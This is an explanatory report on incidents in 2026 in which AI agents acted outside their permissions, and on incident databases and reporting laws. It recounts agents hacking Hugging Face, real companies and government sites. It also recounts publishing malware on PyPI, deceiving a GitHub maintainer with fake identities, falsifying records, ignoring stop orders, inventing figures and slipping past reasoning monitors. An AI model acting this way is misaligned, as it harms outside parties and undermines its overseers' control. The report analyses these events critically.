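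- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed an internal service, staff found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

The first runs that Wijk and colleagues studied began at about 9 p.m. that day. Agents reached the internet again about three hours later. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the message board.

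According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. That seems right, because better isolation would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, and agents that accepted the limits of their task would have stayed away even without it. The alignment failure is harder to fix. A company can close a known security gap in a few days, but changing what a model learned to pursue may require finding and correcting the rewards that taught it.

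OpenAI is less convincing when it calls the incident an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, long-running agents and messages between them. The scale was unusual, but OpenAI's report describes the same behaviour in ordinary training from May onwards, including an agent that tried to break through its restrictions because a spreadsheet task linked to files it could not open. Developers will keep giving persistent agents broken tasks by mistake, and OpenAI says it is difficult to ensure that every training problem can be solved as intended.

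The company also points out that these agents lacked the protections in its products. In a later test, adding the instructions and software from those products reduced attacks on infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. This result is encouraging but preliminary, and it comes from the company's own test. With that reduction, if 1,000 agents in a large run would otherwise attack such systems, about ten still would, and a single agent found the first way into Hugging Face.

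### Stopped models, closer monitoring and a lawsuit

OpenAI began stopping its ExploitGym runs within hours of the alert on 19 July and blocked the test completely the next day. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family, though it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. It said it would allow models to run again only case by case and under tighter restrictions.

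The largest change to monitoring is that OpenAI now monitors the reasoning its most advanced models write as they work during training and evaluations. Previously, it had mostly monitored such reasoning when its staff used models for programming. It aims to cover every case in which a model can use tools. The monitors are supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

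OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about cheating and seemed to assume that the scoring system would not read their reasoning. The system may work less well on future models if they learn to leave such plans out of their reasoning.

Alerts also help only if someone acts on them. OpenAI already had alerts on 27 June and 5 July, so requiring staff to pause when in doubt may prevent more harm than improving detection. The company is also cutting research systems off from the internet more thoroughly, building tools to stop evaluations quickly, and adding training rewards that discourage unsafe behaviour. It was still reviewing how it responds to misaligned behaviour when it published its report.

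On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General sued OpenAI, alleging at least 80 incidents. Such a total depends on where one incident ends and the next begins. The events in OpenAI's report could count as a single incident with a long history or as at least four incidents: the unauthorised internet access in May, the takeover of an internal service that staff discovered on 5 July, the break-in at Hugging Face, and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

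## Other agents that acted outside their permissions

OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face led Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own records. Nine days after that admission, on 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six that had led to a break-in, the earliest in April. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

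The tests came from Irregular, a company that builds hacking exercises for AI developers. In each one, Claude had to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a hidden piece of text, much as in OpenAI's test. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation and had no internet access. They did have access, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

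- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one. In four separate runs it took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that it had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations, published malicious software on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python code. The software was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model went on to enter that company's database.
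- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic's first search missed some transcripts. In August it found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after failing to abort its task. Anthropic published this on 9 September. By then it had searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

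### Whether the models could have known

Anthropic had not told the models which systems were off limits, and hacking exercises often include realistic details. A model that came across a real company's server therefore had some reason to treat it as part of the exercise. In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure".

The models' written reasoning casts some doubt on this. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but continued anyway. Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. When strangers' computers began to install the package, it treated those computers as part of the simulation.

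In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew much of its first explanation. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said about them. It now saw two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which it keeps trying to finish a task even when that could do harm.

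The best evidence for this comes from replays, in which researchers cut off the record of a run at a chosen point, changed some of what the model had seen and let it continue from there. Stronger signs that the situation was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. If it had attacked only because it thought nothing was real, the stronger signs should have made it attack less.

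The researchers also showed individual results from the run to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system, which suggests that the model could read the evidence well enough when it had no attack to finish. However, the copies also would not have seen Anthropic's false statement that there was no internet access, which may explain part of the difference.

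In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself. But the model continued its attack in most of the replays, so its earlier stop looked more like luck. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

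Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the attacks. One type, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. OpenAI's main change after the Hugging Face incident was to monitor its models' reasoning more widely, so it may face the same problem. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour in its tests.

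### Nineteen actions in a British government test

That July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found another case, this time in tests where it had deliberately given the models internet access. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted hacking exercises. As OpenAI had done in its own test, AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

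In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It had wrongly assumed that the project was part of the exercise, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). When the project's maintainer objected, the model created fake identities to vouch for the code and edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused again, and the run ended when it reached its time limit.

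AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. They counted 19 unsanctioned actions, such as sending people malicious files and planting hidden instructions for other AI systems, but found no evidence of real-world harm.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
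| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

AISI describes its total as a count, not a rate, according to the cybersecurity group Red Sky Alliance. The overall 8% depends on how many times each model was run. With 100 runs of Mythos 5 and 22 runs of the five models that caused no trouble, the same behaviour would have produced about 17%.

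The 8% rate is an even worse guide to ordinary use. AISI had told every agent to break into something, and the agents ran without the safeguards that come with the public versions. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The runs affected each other too, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. If agents acted outside their permissions in 8% of ordinary tasks, a service handling a million tasks a day would produce about 80,000 such cases daily, and the people affected would surely have noticed.

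In its July search, Anthropic found a very different share, six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The two figures are compatible because most of Anthropic's runs presumably had no working internet connection, while AISI's agents had one by design.

The comparison between models is more useful because they attempted the same two exercises. Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in nine of 43 runs, and all the other models combined did so in one of 79. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance, but the evidence is somewhat weaker than it appears because agents left accounts for one another.

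### Telling Mythos 5 that it was wrong

On 23 October Anthropic and AISI published further analyses of the GitHub attack. Anthropic corrected the model after the attack, in replays of the run, but some news coverage gave the impression that the company had told the model to stop during the attack. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), for example, reports that the model persisted after the company told it that it was on the "incorrect path".

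Mythos 5 went ahead with the attack in 83% of replays that started just before it. That fell to 13% when researchers edited the model's notes to warn that it could harm real people, Infobae reports. Once the attack had begun, the model stopped by itself in only 2% of replays, or 5% when it was given clear evidence that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic called the effect "momentum". After several steps, the model's own progress notes seemed to confirm that its plan was legitimate.

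A warning prevented most attacks if it came early and almost none if it came late. A developer who finds an agent in the middle of such an attack should probably cut off its access instead of sending it a message. The exact percentages matter less, because they depend on where the researchers started the replays and how they worded the warnings.

In August, AISI was unsure how far the model recognised that its targets were real people, according to its technical report, quoted by Willison. The October work makes ignorance a less convincing explanation. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari reports that AISI found the model often admitted that continuing would cause harm and then continued. It also frequently justified its actions by describing real targets as simulated.

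Three other models that Anthropic tested under similar conditions began the attack less often, in 0% to 13% of replays. AISI also saw other models carry out unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations.

### What Anthropic paused

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that internal and external tests had since resumed. The company had also paused for several weeks the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. Most of that training had restarted, but some high-risk tasks remained on hold until staff could review them.

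Outside testers who use unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking must now follow stricter rules. They must confirm that a task has a solution, check that the test environment is sealed and watch each run live. They must also phrase limits as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of descriptions, such as "You do not have internet access". If a model finds that it does have access, it may conclude that a limit phrased as a description no longer applies, whereas an order still holds.

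The company has also agreed to an investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information with it. OpenAI gave its investigators much narrower terms after the Hugging Face break-in.

### Government sites and a false murder tip

More cases came to light over the next three months. Several involve Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems and searched public websites for traces of agents. The table lists only some of the best-known cases, and most of its dates come from the Associated Press.

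| Date of event (2026) | Made public | Developer | What the agent did | Who found or revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 18 September | Google (Gemini) | Entered three companies' systems in tests run by Irregular | Google, after The Wall Street Journal asked |
| By early August | 5 August | Meta (Muse) | Entered another company's systems in a test run by Irregular | Meta |
| 28 May and 9 June | 28 September | Unconfirmed, possibly OpenAI | Apparently tried and failed to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada | Transluce |
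| 18 June | 24 September | OpenAI | Entered a portal for Australian Medicare statistics | Australia's prime minister, after a call with OpenAI's chief executive |
| By late September | 25 September | OpenAI | Used public data on the sites of the SEC and the US Census Bureau in unexpected ways | OpenAI |
| By late September | 25 September | Apparently OpenAI | Tried and failed to hack the site of the US Education Department's civil rights office | Transluce |
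| 18 July | 9 October | Anthropic (Claude Haiku 4.5) | Sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to Philadelphia police | Anthropic |

The known harm in these cases was small. The Medicare portal held aggregate figures on health spending, and the Australian government said the agent had not accessed anyone's personal information. OpenAI found no sign that its agents had compromised the SEC or the Census Bureau. On 28 September it delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had safety concerns about unauthorised behaviour.

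Delays in disclosure caused more anger. Australians learned of the Medicare incident 98 days after it happened, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. AISI disclosed its own incident a week after discovering it, which shows that quick disclosure is possible when someone is watching the system as the incident happens.

In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic had told Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved killing and had a form for tips. The model submitted a tip saying that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The police department's spam filter caught the message before it reached detectives.

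Freedom Bunker's *Claude Calls The Cops* (2026), a blog post very hostile to Anthropic, says the company discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, making purchases or entering personal data, but did not mention submitting forms.

### Replit's database and an inbox

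Two earlier cases happened in ordinary use, after the user had given a clear order. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit and had told it to make no further changes. The agent then deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and told him that he could not restore it, although he was able to. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised to keep development databases separate from live ones.

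In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer. She asked it to suggest emails to delete and to wait for her approval, but it began deleting emails without it. She told it from her phone to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer and shut it down. Yue thought her inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation and lost her instruction to wait in the process.

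Both accounts come from the users, who published screenshots. This is much weaker evidence than the transcripts and replays available to Anthropic. The people harmed had chosen to use the agents, whereas the maintainer on GitHub had no part in the test that targeted him.

### Four causes and the case for misalignment

Several of these incidents had more than one cause.

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
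| Misconfigured test | Anthropic's four incidents, Muse, probably Gemini, some of AISI's runs |
| Excessive permissions | AISI's runs, the police tip, Replit, OpenClaw |
| Pressure to persist | Mythos 5 on PyPI and GitHub, the early version of Opus 4.6 |
| Disregard of a clear order | Replit, OpenClaw |

The cases involving government websites are harder to classify. OpenAI said of the Medicare incident that its models "took actions we did not intend", which would be true of either misalignment or a simple mistake.

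The tests themselves put more pressure on the agents to persist than explicit instructions did, as with the impossible tasks OpenAI's agents faced. The early version of Opus 4.6 apparently tried to give up and could not. But a hard task does not fully explain Mythos 5's behaviour at AISI, because in some runs it went outside the limits even though it had what it needed to solve the exercise properly.

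A misconfigured test can explain how an agent could reach a stranger's computer, but not why the agent would attack it, so the misconfiguration doesn't rule misalignment in or out. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an incident monitor entry dated 1 September, attributes Anthropic's first three incidents to a malfunction caused by misconfigured tests. Eight days later, Anthropic no longer thought that explanation was sufficient.

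Mythos 5 provides the strongest evidence of misalignment, especially on GitHub, where it deceived a real person to get its code accepted. Anthropic stresses that the model never had a goal of its own and was always trying to solve the exercise. That is reassuring, but Shah and colleagues' definition of misalignment does not require an independent goal, and the Hugging Face agents were also trying to pass a test.

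The evidence against Opus 4.7 is weaker. It knew its target was real but assumed it had permission, and it attacked much less often in replays that included signs that it lacked permission. The false police tip looks more like a mistake, since the model was making up sample content and seems to have had nothing to gain from misleading the police. Judging Gemini and Muse fairly would require their reasoning as well as a list of what they broke into.

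The Replit and OpenClaw incidents support only a weak claim of misalignment, although both agents acted against clear instructions. OpenClaw may have lost the instruction to wait, in which case it did not defy it. It also may not have read Yue's later messages until it had finished the actions under way. Replit's agent said afterwards that it had panicked, but a model can give a plausible reason for its behaviour whether or not the reason is true. Accepting that explanation would be similar to Anthropic's error of relying on what Claude said it believed.

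Some experimental evidence suggests that training can produce this sort of misalignment. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In later simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems to get a high score. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models went nearly as far. Flawed training tasks therefore probably contributed to the summer's incidents, although Anthropic could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

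## How incidents have been collected and who must report them

Researchers began to list AI failures years before any law required companies to report them. In 2016 Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, published a timeline of failures that started in the 1950s and included the 2010 flash crash. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, published a narrower list of systems that achieved their goal as specified but not as intended. In one of her best-known examples, a program learning a boat-racing game scored more points than human players without finishing the race, by circling in one place and hitting the same targets repeatedly. Joel Lehman and colleagues collected similar stories that year from researchers who use simulated evolution to develop programs and virtual creatures.

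The boat harmed nobody, but its behavior was a small-scale version of what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, when they pursued a passing score instead of solving the task. The lists were less useful for counting or comparing failures, because each compiler decided what to include and readers had no standard way to refer to the same event.

### From news article to numbered incident

The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020. In Partnership on AI's launch announcement, *When AI Systems Fail*, Sean McGregor wrote that it was modeled on aviation incident reporting and on Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public list that gives each known software flaw a permanent number. He credited decades of improvements prompted by incidents with cutting aviation deaths eightyfold since 1970, though aircraft probably also became safer for other reasons.

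The comparison with aviation has an obvious weakness, because US airlines must report accidents and incidents to their regulator, whereas nobody had to report anything to the new database. According to the AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, the first entries came from web searches. Yampolskiy and another researcher, Catherine Olsson, supplied links from their own lists. A research assistant, Sam Yoon, took keywords from those links, searched Google and read the promising results on the first three pages. He left out cases that were hypothetical, academic or harmless, which would exclude the boat. The database calls the result a collection of "public incidents" because it contains only what the press or researchers had noticed.

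Anyone can now submit a case, for example by sending in an article about the database that Replit's agent deleted. The submitter enters the article's link, title, author, date and text in a form. The submission joins a queue, and an editor checks whether the event fits the definition of an incident. If the event is already in the incident database, the editor adds the article to its entry as another report. If the event fits but is new, the editor creates an incident with a number, title, date and short description, and lists the alleged developer, deployer and victims.

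*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the cases that editors find hardest. One is the Dutch benefits scandal, incident 101, which has no clear beginning or end. The editors could not tell exactly when the faulty parts of the system came into use, and the harm to families continued long after the checks. A parliamentary inquiry has since dated the launch of the risk model, but the false accusations began earlier. Editors also have to choose between recording the whole scandal as one incident and recording one for each family, which would create more than 30,000 incidents.

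Repeated failures are hard to record for a similar reason. A single driver-assistance system may cause many crashes, and news reports often lack the details needed to tell them apart. A chatbot used by millions of people can mislead thousands of them even if it rarely makes mistakes. In 2022, McGregor, Paeth and a colleague proposed recording repeats as "variants" of a known incident if they involve the same system, the same causes and similar harm.

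Some harm is spread across so many people that it is hard to identify a particular victim. In incident 348, YouTube reportedly recommended more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the election result, but it is hard to say whether this harmed any particular viewer. The editors include such cases because society as a whole may suffer, but find them the hardest to analyse and compare. Facebook's ranking of posts in Myanmar raises the same difficulty.

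Editors also lack facts that only the company has, and some that nobody has. A company may never have kept the relevant logs, or may have lost them. Even perfect logs might not show whether the harm would have happened without the AI system. Paeth and colleagues conclude that compulsory reporting would still leave gaps, and argue that databases should record uncertainty openly, as aviation and computer security have learned to do.

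### Editors, language models and curators

The OECD's monitor uses language models for most of the work that editors do at the AI Incident Database. Since November 2024, according to the OECD, it has processed the news in five steps:

1. A news service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor retrieves the groups tagged with AI topics, about 1,000 a day.
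2. A small language model reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models classify the individual articles in the same way, and the event takes the most common label among them.
4. Another model reads three articles from leading outlets and writes the title, summary, country, type of harm and severity.
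5. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The OECD says in one place that this yields about ten incidents and hazards a day, and in another that it yields 30. The lower figure is consistent with the count of roughly 330 a month in Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*.

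The third step can misclassify an event because it uses the label that most of the articles received. Suppose three newspapers report that a warehouse robot struck a worker, but only one mentions that she broke her arm. If the models label the other two articles as hazards, the monitor will record a hazard even though the robot injured someone.

In the fourth step, the model writes the summary when the event enters the monitor, so the summary can preserve an early explanation that later proves inadequate, as with Anthropic's hacking tests. The monitor also stops adding articles to an event after four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as separate events. This is a serious limitation for cases that end in lawsuits. The OECD does not check whether the articles are accurate.

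AIAAIC's staff select cases by hand from public sources. They include controversies as well as incidents, so they can record a dispute over an algorithm before anyone has identified a specific injury.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), the newest of the four collections, covers only AI agents and similar systems. The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and other incident databases. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records. Each record needed a working link and an exact quotation that established the event. The researchers set aside 52 leads that lacked this support.

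The registry separates harm that happened from harm that somebody showed to be possible. Replit's agent destroyed real data, so its case counts as realised harm. In June 2025 researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak information. Nobody documented any harm to a customer, so that case counts only as demonstrated harm. The AI Incident Database might not accept the Copilot case as an incident, because the danger had not yet produced a specific harm or near harm.

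| Collection | Source | Unit | Selection | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public reports, mostly news, that anyone can submit | Incident, with one or more reports | Alleged harm or near harm that involves an AI system | Human editors |
| AIAAIC | Public sources | Incident or controversy | Events involving AI, algorithms or automation | Human curators |
| OECD monitor | News articles grouped by event | Incident or hazard | Fit with the OECD's definitions | Language models |
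| Agent Incident Registry | 17 kinds of public source | Event, campaign or vulnerability | Involves an agent-specific mechanism and has a link and quotation | One curator, then a second reviewer |

The Agent Incident Registry's second reviewer could see the curator's labels, so the review was not an independent test of them. The registry also excludes older kinds of models used to decide eligibility, so it would leave out the Dutch risk model. All four collections depend on somebody making an event public, so none could have recorded the Medicare incident in the months before Australians heard about it.

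### What the law requires

Legal duties to report incidents could fill some of these gaps. The United States has had such a duty for cars since June 2021, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. The order applies if an automated driving system or an advanced driver-assistance system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. The agency publishes the reports as data files, though companies can ask it to withhold parts as confidential business information.

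This order would have required Uber to report Elaine Herzberg's death, but not a near miss in which a test car braked late and just avoided a pedestrian. The files also don't show how far each company's cars drove. A company with 20 crashes may be safer than one with ten if its cars drove three times as far.

The EU's AI Act covers many more kinds of system. It requires providers to report "serious incidents", which Sidhu and colleagues quote as those that directly or indirectly lead to any of the following:

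- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits, to report serious incidents. Providers have two days to report a serious disruption of infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report any other incident.

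The reporting duty in Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026). But a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The rules that define high-risk systems are in the same chapter as those requirements, so the reporting duty may have little practical effect before those dates.

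Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Companies that build a product on their own general-purpose model report to the AI Office instead of a national authority.

The EU rules leave out near misses. As *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* notes, harm must occur before a report is due, except for some breaches of fundamental rights. The word "irreversible" also narrows the duty considerably. Read literally, it would exclude a citywide blackout that engineers fixed after a day. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, the definition omits many harms that most people would call serious.

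The duty to report also depends on an organisation recognising its own failure. The Dutch tax authority at first denied that it used nationality to select claimants for extra checks, and an agency that believed this about its model would have found nothing to report.

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies to developers of the largest models. Such a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds of event that qualify:

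- someone obtains, alters or steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The deception clause applies even if no one was harmed, but it excludes tests designed to bring out deception. The law counts a single event as "catastrophic" only if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

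The break-in at Hugging Face shows how narrow these categories are. Nobody died or was injured, so only the deception clause could apply. The agents did falsify records of their actions, and OpenAI had designed the test to bring out hacking, not deception of its own staff. Whether OpenAI had to report the episode would therefore probably depend on whether it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which OpenAI would have to judge first.

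Another gap, suggested by the lawsuits over ChatGPT, is that a developer may see a dangerous conversation in its logs but never learn that the user died. It may also see that a model helped someone with a biological weapon but never learn of any resulting harm. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* argues for reporting before harm occurs when there is little time to act, the damage could be severe and irreversible, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its result.

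New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version covered disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Lawmakers then adopted California's definition, so the New York law has much the same gaps as California's.

Most other countries have no comparable duty. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) contains 105 records on the reporting of serious incidents, of which 27 describe a provision that requires or recommends some kind of report and 78 confirm that a jurisdiction lacks a particular rule. The study recorded 45 AI governance provisions in Australia and 44 in Britain, but only two in each country concerned serious incidents.

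Even where companies must report incidents, the public may learn very little. The car regulator is the only one of these authorities with a substantial public record of individual reports. Under EU law, companies send reports to authorities, which do not have to combine or publish them. California exempts individual reports from public-records requests, but its emergency office must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. No individual report filed under the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53 appears to be public. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which assesses governments' rules, sensibly treats a duty to report and the publication of official records as separate achievements.

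### OpenAI's disclosure framework

In September 2026 OpenAI promised to publish more about its models' misbehaviour after outsiders revealed a case it had kept quiet. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found that OpenAI's agents had written about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers. The site had received around 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

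OpenAI had known about the posts but had not disclosed them. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, it said they were not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. That explanation is less convincing because the agents had acted outside OpenAI's systems. People who ran or read the wiki had an interest in knowing who was writing on it, even if OpenAI had already published similar cases.

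The company published its rules on 16 September in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment staff then try to establish what happened and whether it affected anyone outside the company, and decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

| Track | Type of case | Target for publication |
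|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs some technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex, or may require telling a third party | None |

A published report should describe what happened, any harm, how OpenAI discovered it and what the company will do next. OpenAI says it may publish before it has fixed the problem, which is an improvement. Previously, it often waited to combine several cases in one report or include them in the documentation for a new model.

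OpenAI's framework sets no deadline for the cases that matter most to outsiders. The break-in at Hugging Face would have gone on the slow track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The Medicare incident presumably belonged there too, because it involved another organisation's system. Australia's prime minister revealed that incident eight days after OpenAI published the framework. OpenAI could set a deadline for telling the people affected, even though some complex cases need a long investigation.

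OpenAI released its first six reports with the framework. In one, an unreleased model altered the summaries it used to continue its own work, so that later steps would disregard its normal constraints. In another, a model that had to find earnings figures used access keys without permission. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that the model invented the figures when it still couldn't find them. A third model knew the answer to a question about the size of lakes but had no source for it, so it uploaded a file to the internet and cited that.

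OpenAI said it had observed the behaviour in the previous six months, but at least one case dates from October 2025, 11 months before it became public. These could both be true if staff noticed the case some time after it happened.

As OpenAI warns, the reports cannot show how often such behaviour occurs. The company found 27 instances of the altered summaries and described them all in one report, but it could have written a separate report for each.

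The framework is also voluntary, and OpenAI decides what to publish about itself. The company said it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators. It is working on ways to report incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Shared criteria would help, since Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also disclosed cases months after they happened.

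### Four of 307 incidents in company filings

Companies listed on US stock exchanges have another reason to disclose incidents, because they must tell investors about "material" risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. Courts can hold a company liable for misleading investors about these risks.

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, tested how often companies' filings tell investors about AI incidents. Among 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026, they found 307 that involved 21 listed US companies. For each incident, they read the company's annual, quarterly and special filings from the following 12 months and recorded the strongest disclosure. The levels ranged from a description of the incident itself, through a related legal consequence or a general warning about the technology, to no disclosure.

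The companies described the incident itself in only four of the 307 cases, or 1.3%.

*Whose Risks Count?*, by Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, found much the same in a larger sample. They used language models to match incidents from three databases with filings by the companies involved, and checked samples by hand. The companies had reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents themselves (1.7%). Both studies drew on the AI Incident Database, so they probably share some incidents, and the second result is only partly independent of the first.

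The second study also checked whether the filings warned of the same type of risk. They did for half of the incidents, usually in a passage the company had written before the event. Companies seldom added anything specific about an incident afterwards. Tesla had warned of the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents, but Meta before only 41%.

Filings warned of the relevant risk in 67% of incidents where a system failed, made errors or came under attack, and in 2% of incidents involving harm to society, such as disinformation or the concentration of power. A company that sells a faulty product can expect recalls and lawsuits, but it may pay nothing for damage to public debate. Allmendinger and colleagues cannot tell whether companies judged the omitted risks immaterial or failed to disclose material ones.

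The 1.3% figure shows that companies' reports to investors are a poor substitute for an incident register, but not that companies illegally hid the other 303 incidents from investors. One misleading AI answer in Google Search, for example, is unlikely to affect Alphabet's share price. Most of the 9,001 incidents in the larger collection involved no company that files with the SEC. OpenAI, which was not among the companies studied, had more incidents than any of them except Alphabet.

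*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the SEC specify which AI incidents are material. Its examples include major outages and errors that force a company to compensate or assist many customers. This would make filings more consistent but would still leave out harm that costs the company nothing. The SEC has so far declined to adopt rules specific to AI.

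### Confidential reports and who can read them

Aviation also has a voluntary system, in which pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report mistakes and close calls to NASA, the US space agency, which does not regulate them. NASA removes identifying details and publishes many of the reports. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation, but the protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

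People who fear punishment often don't report near misses, which are mistakes that harmed nobody and are easy to hide. AI developers keep similar mistakes secret, and Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for collecting near misses in AI. They also cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. If those people expect blame or a lawsuit, a company could lose more than a third of its incident reports.

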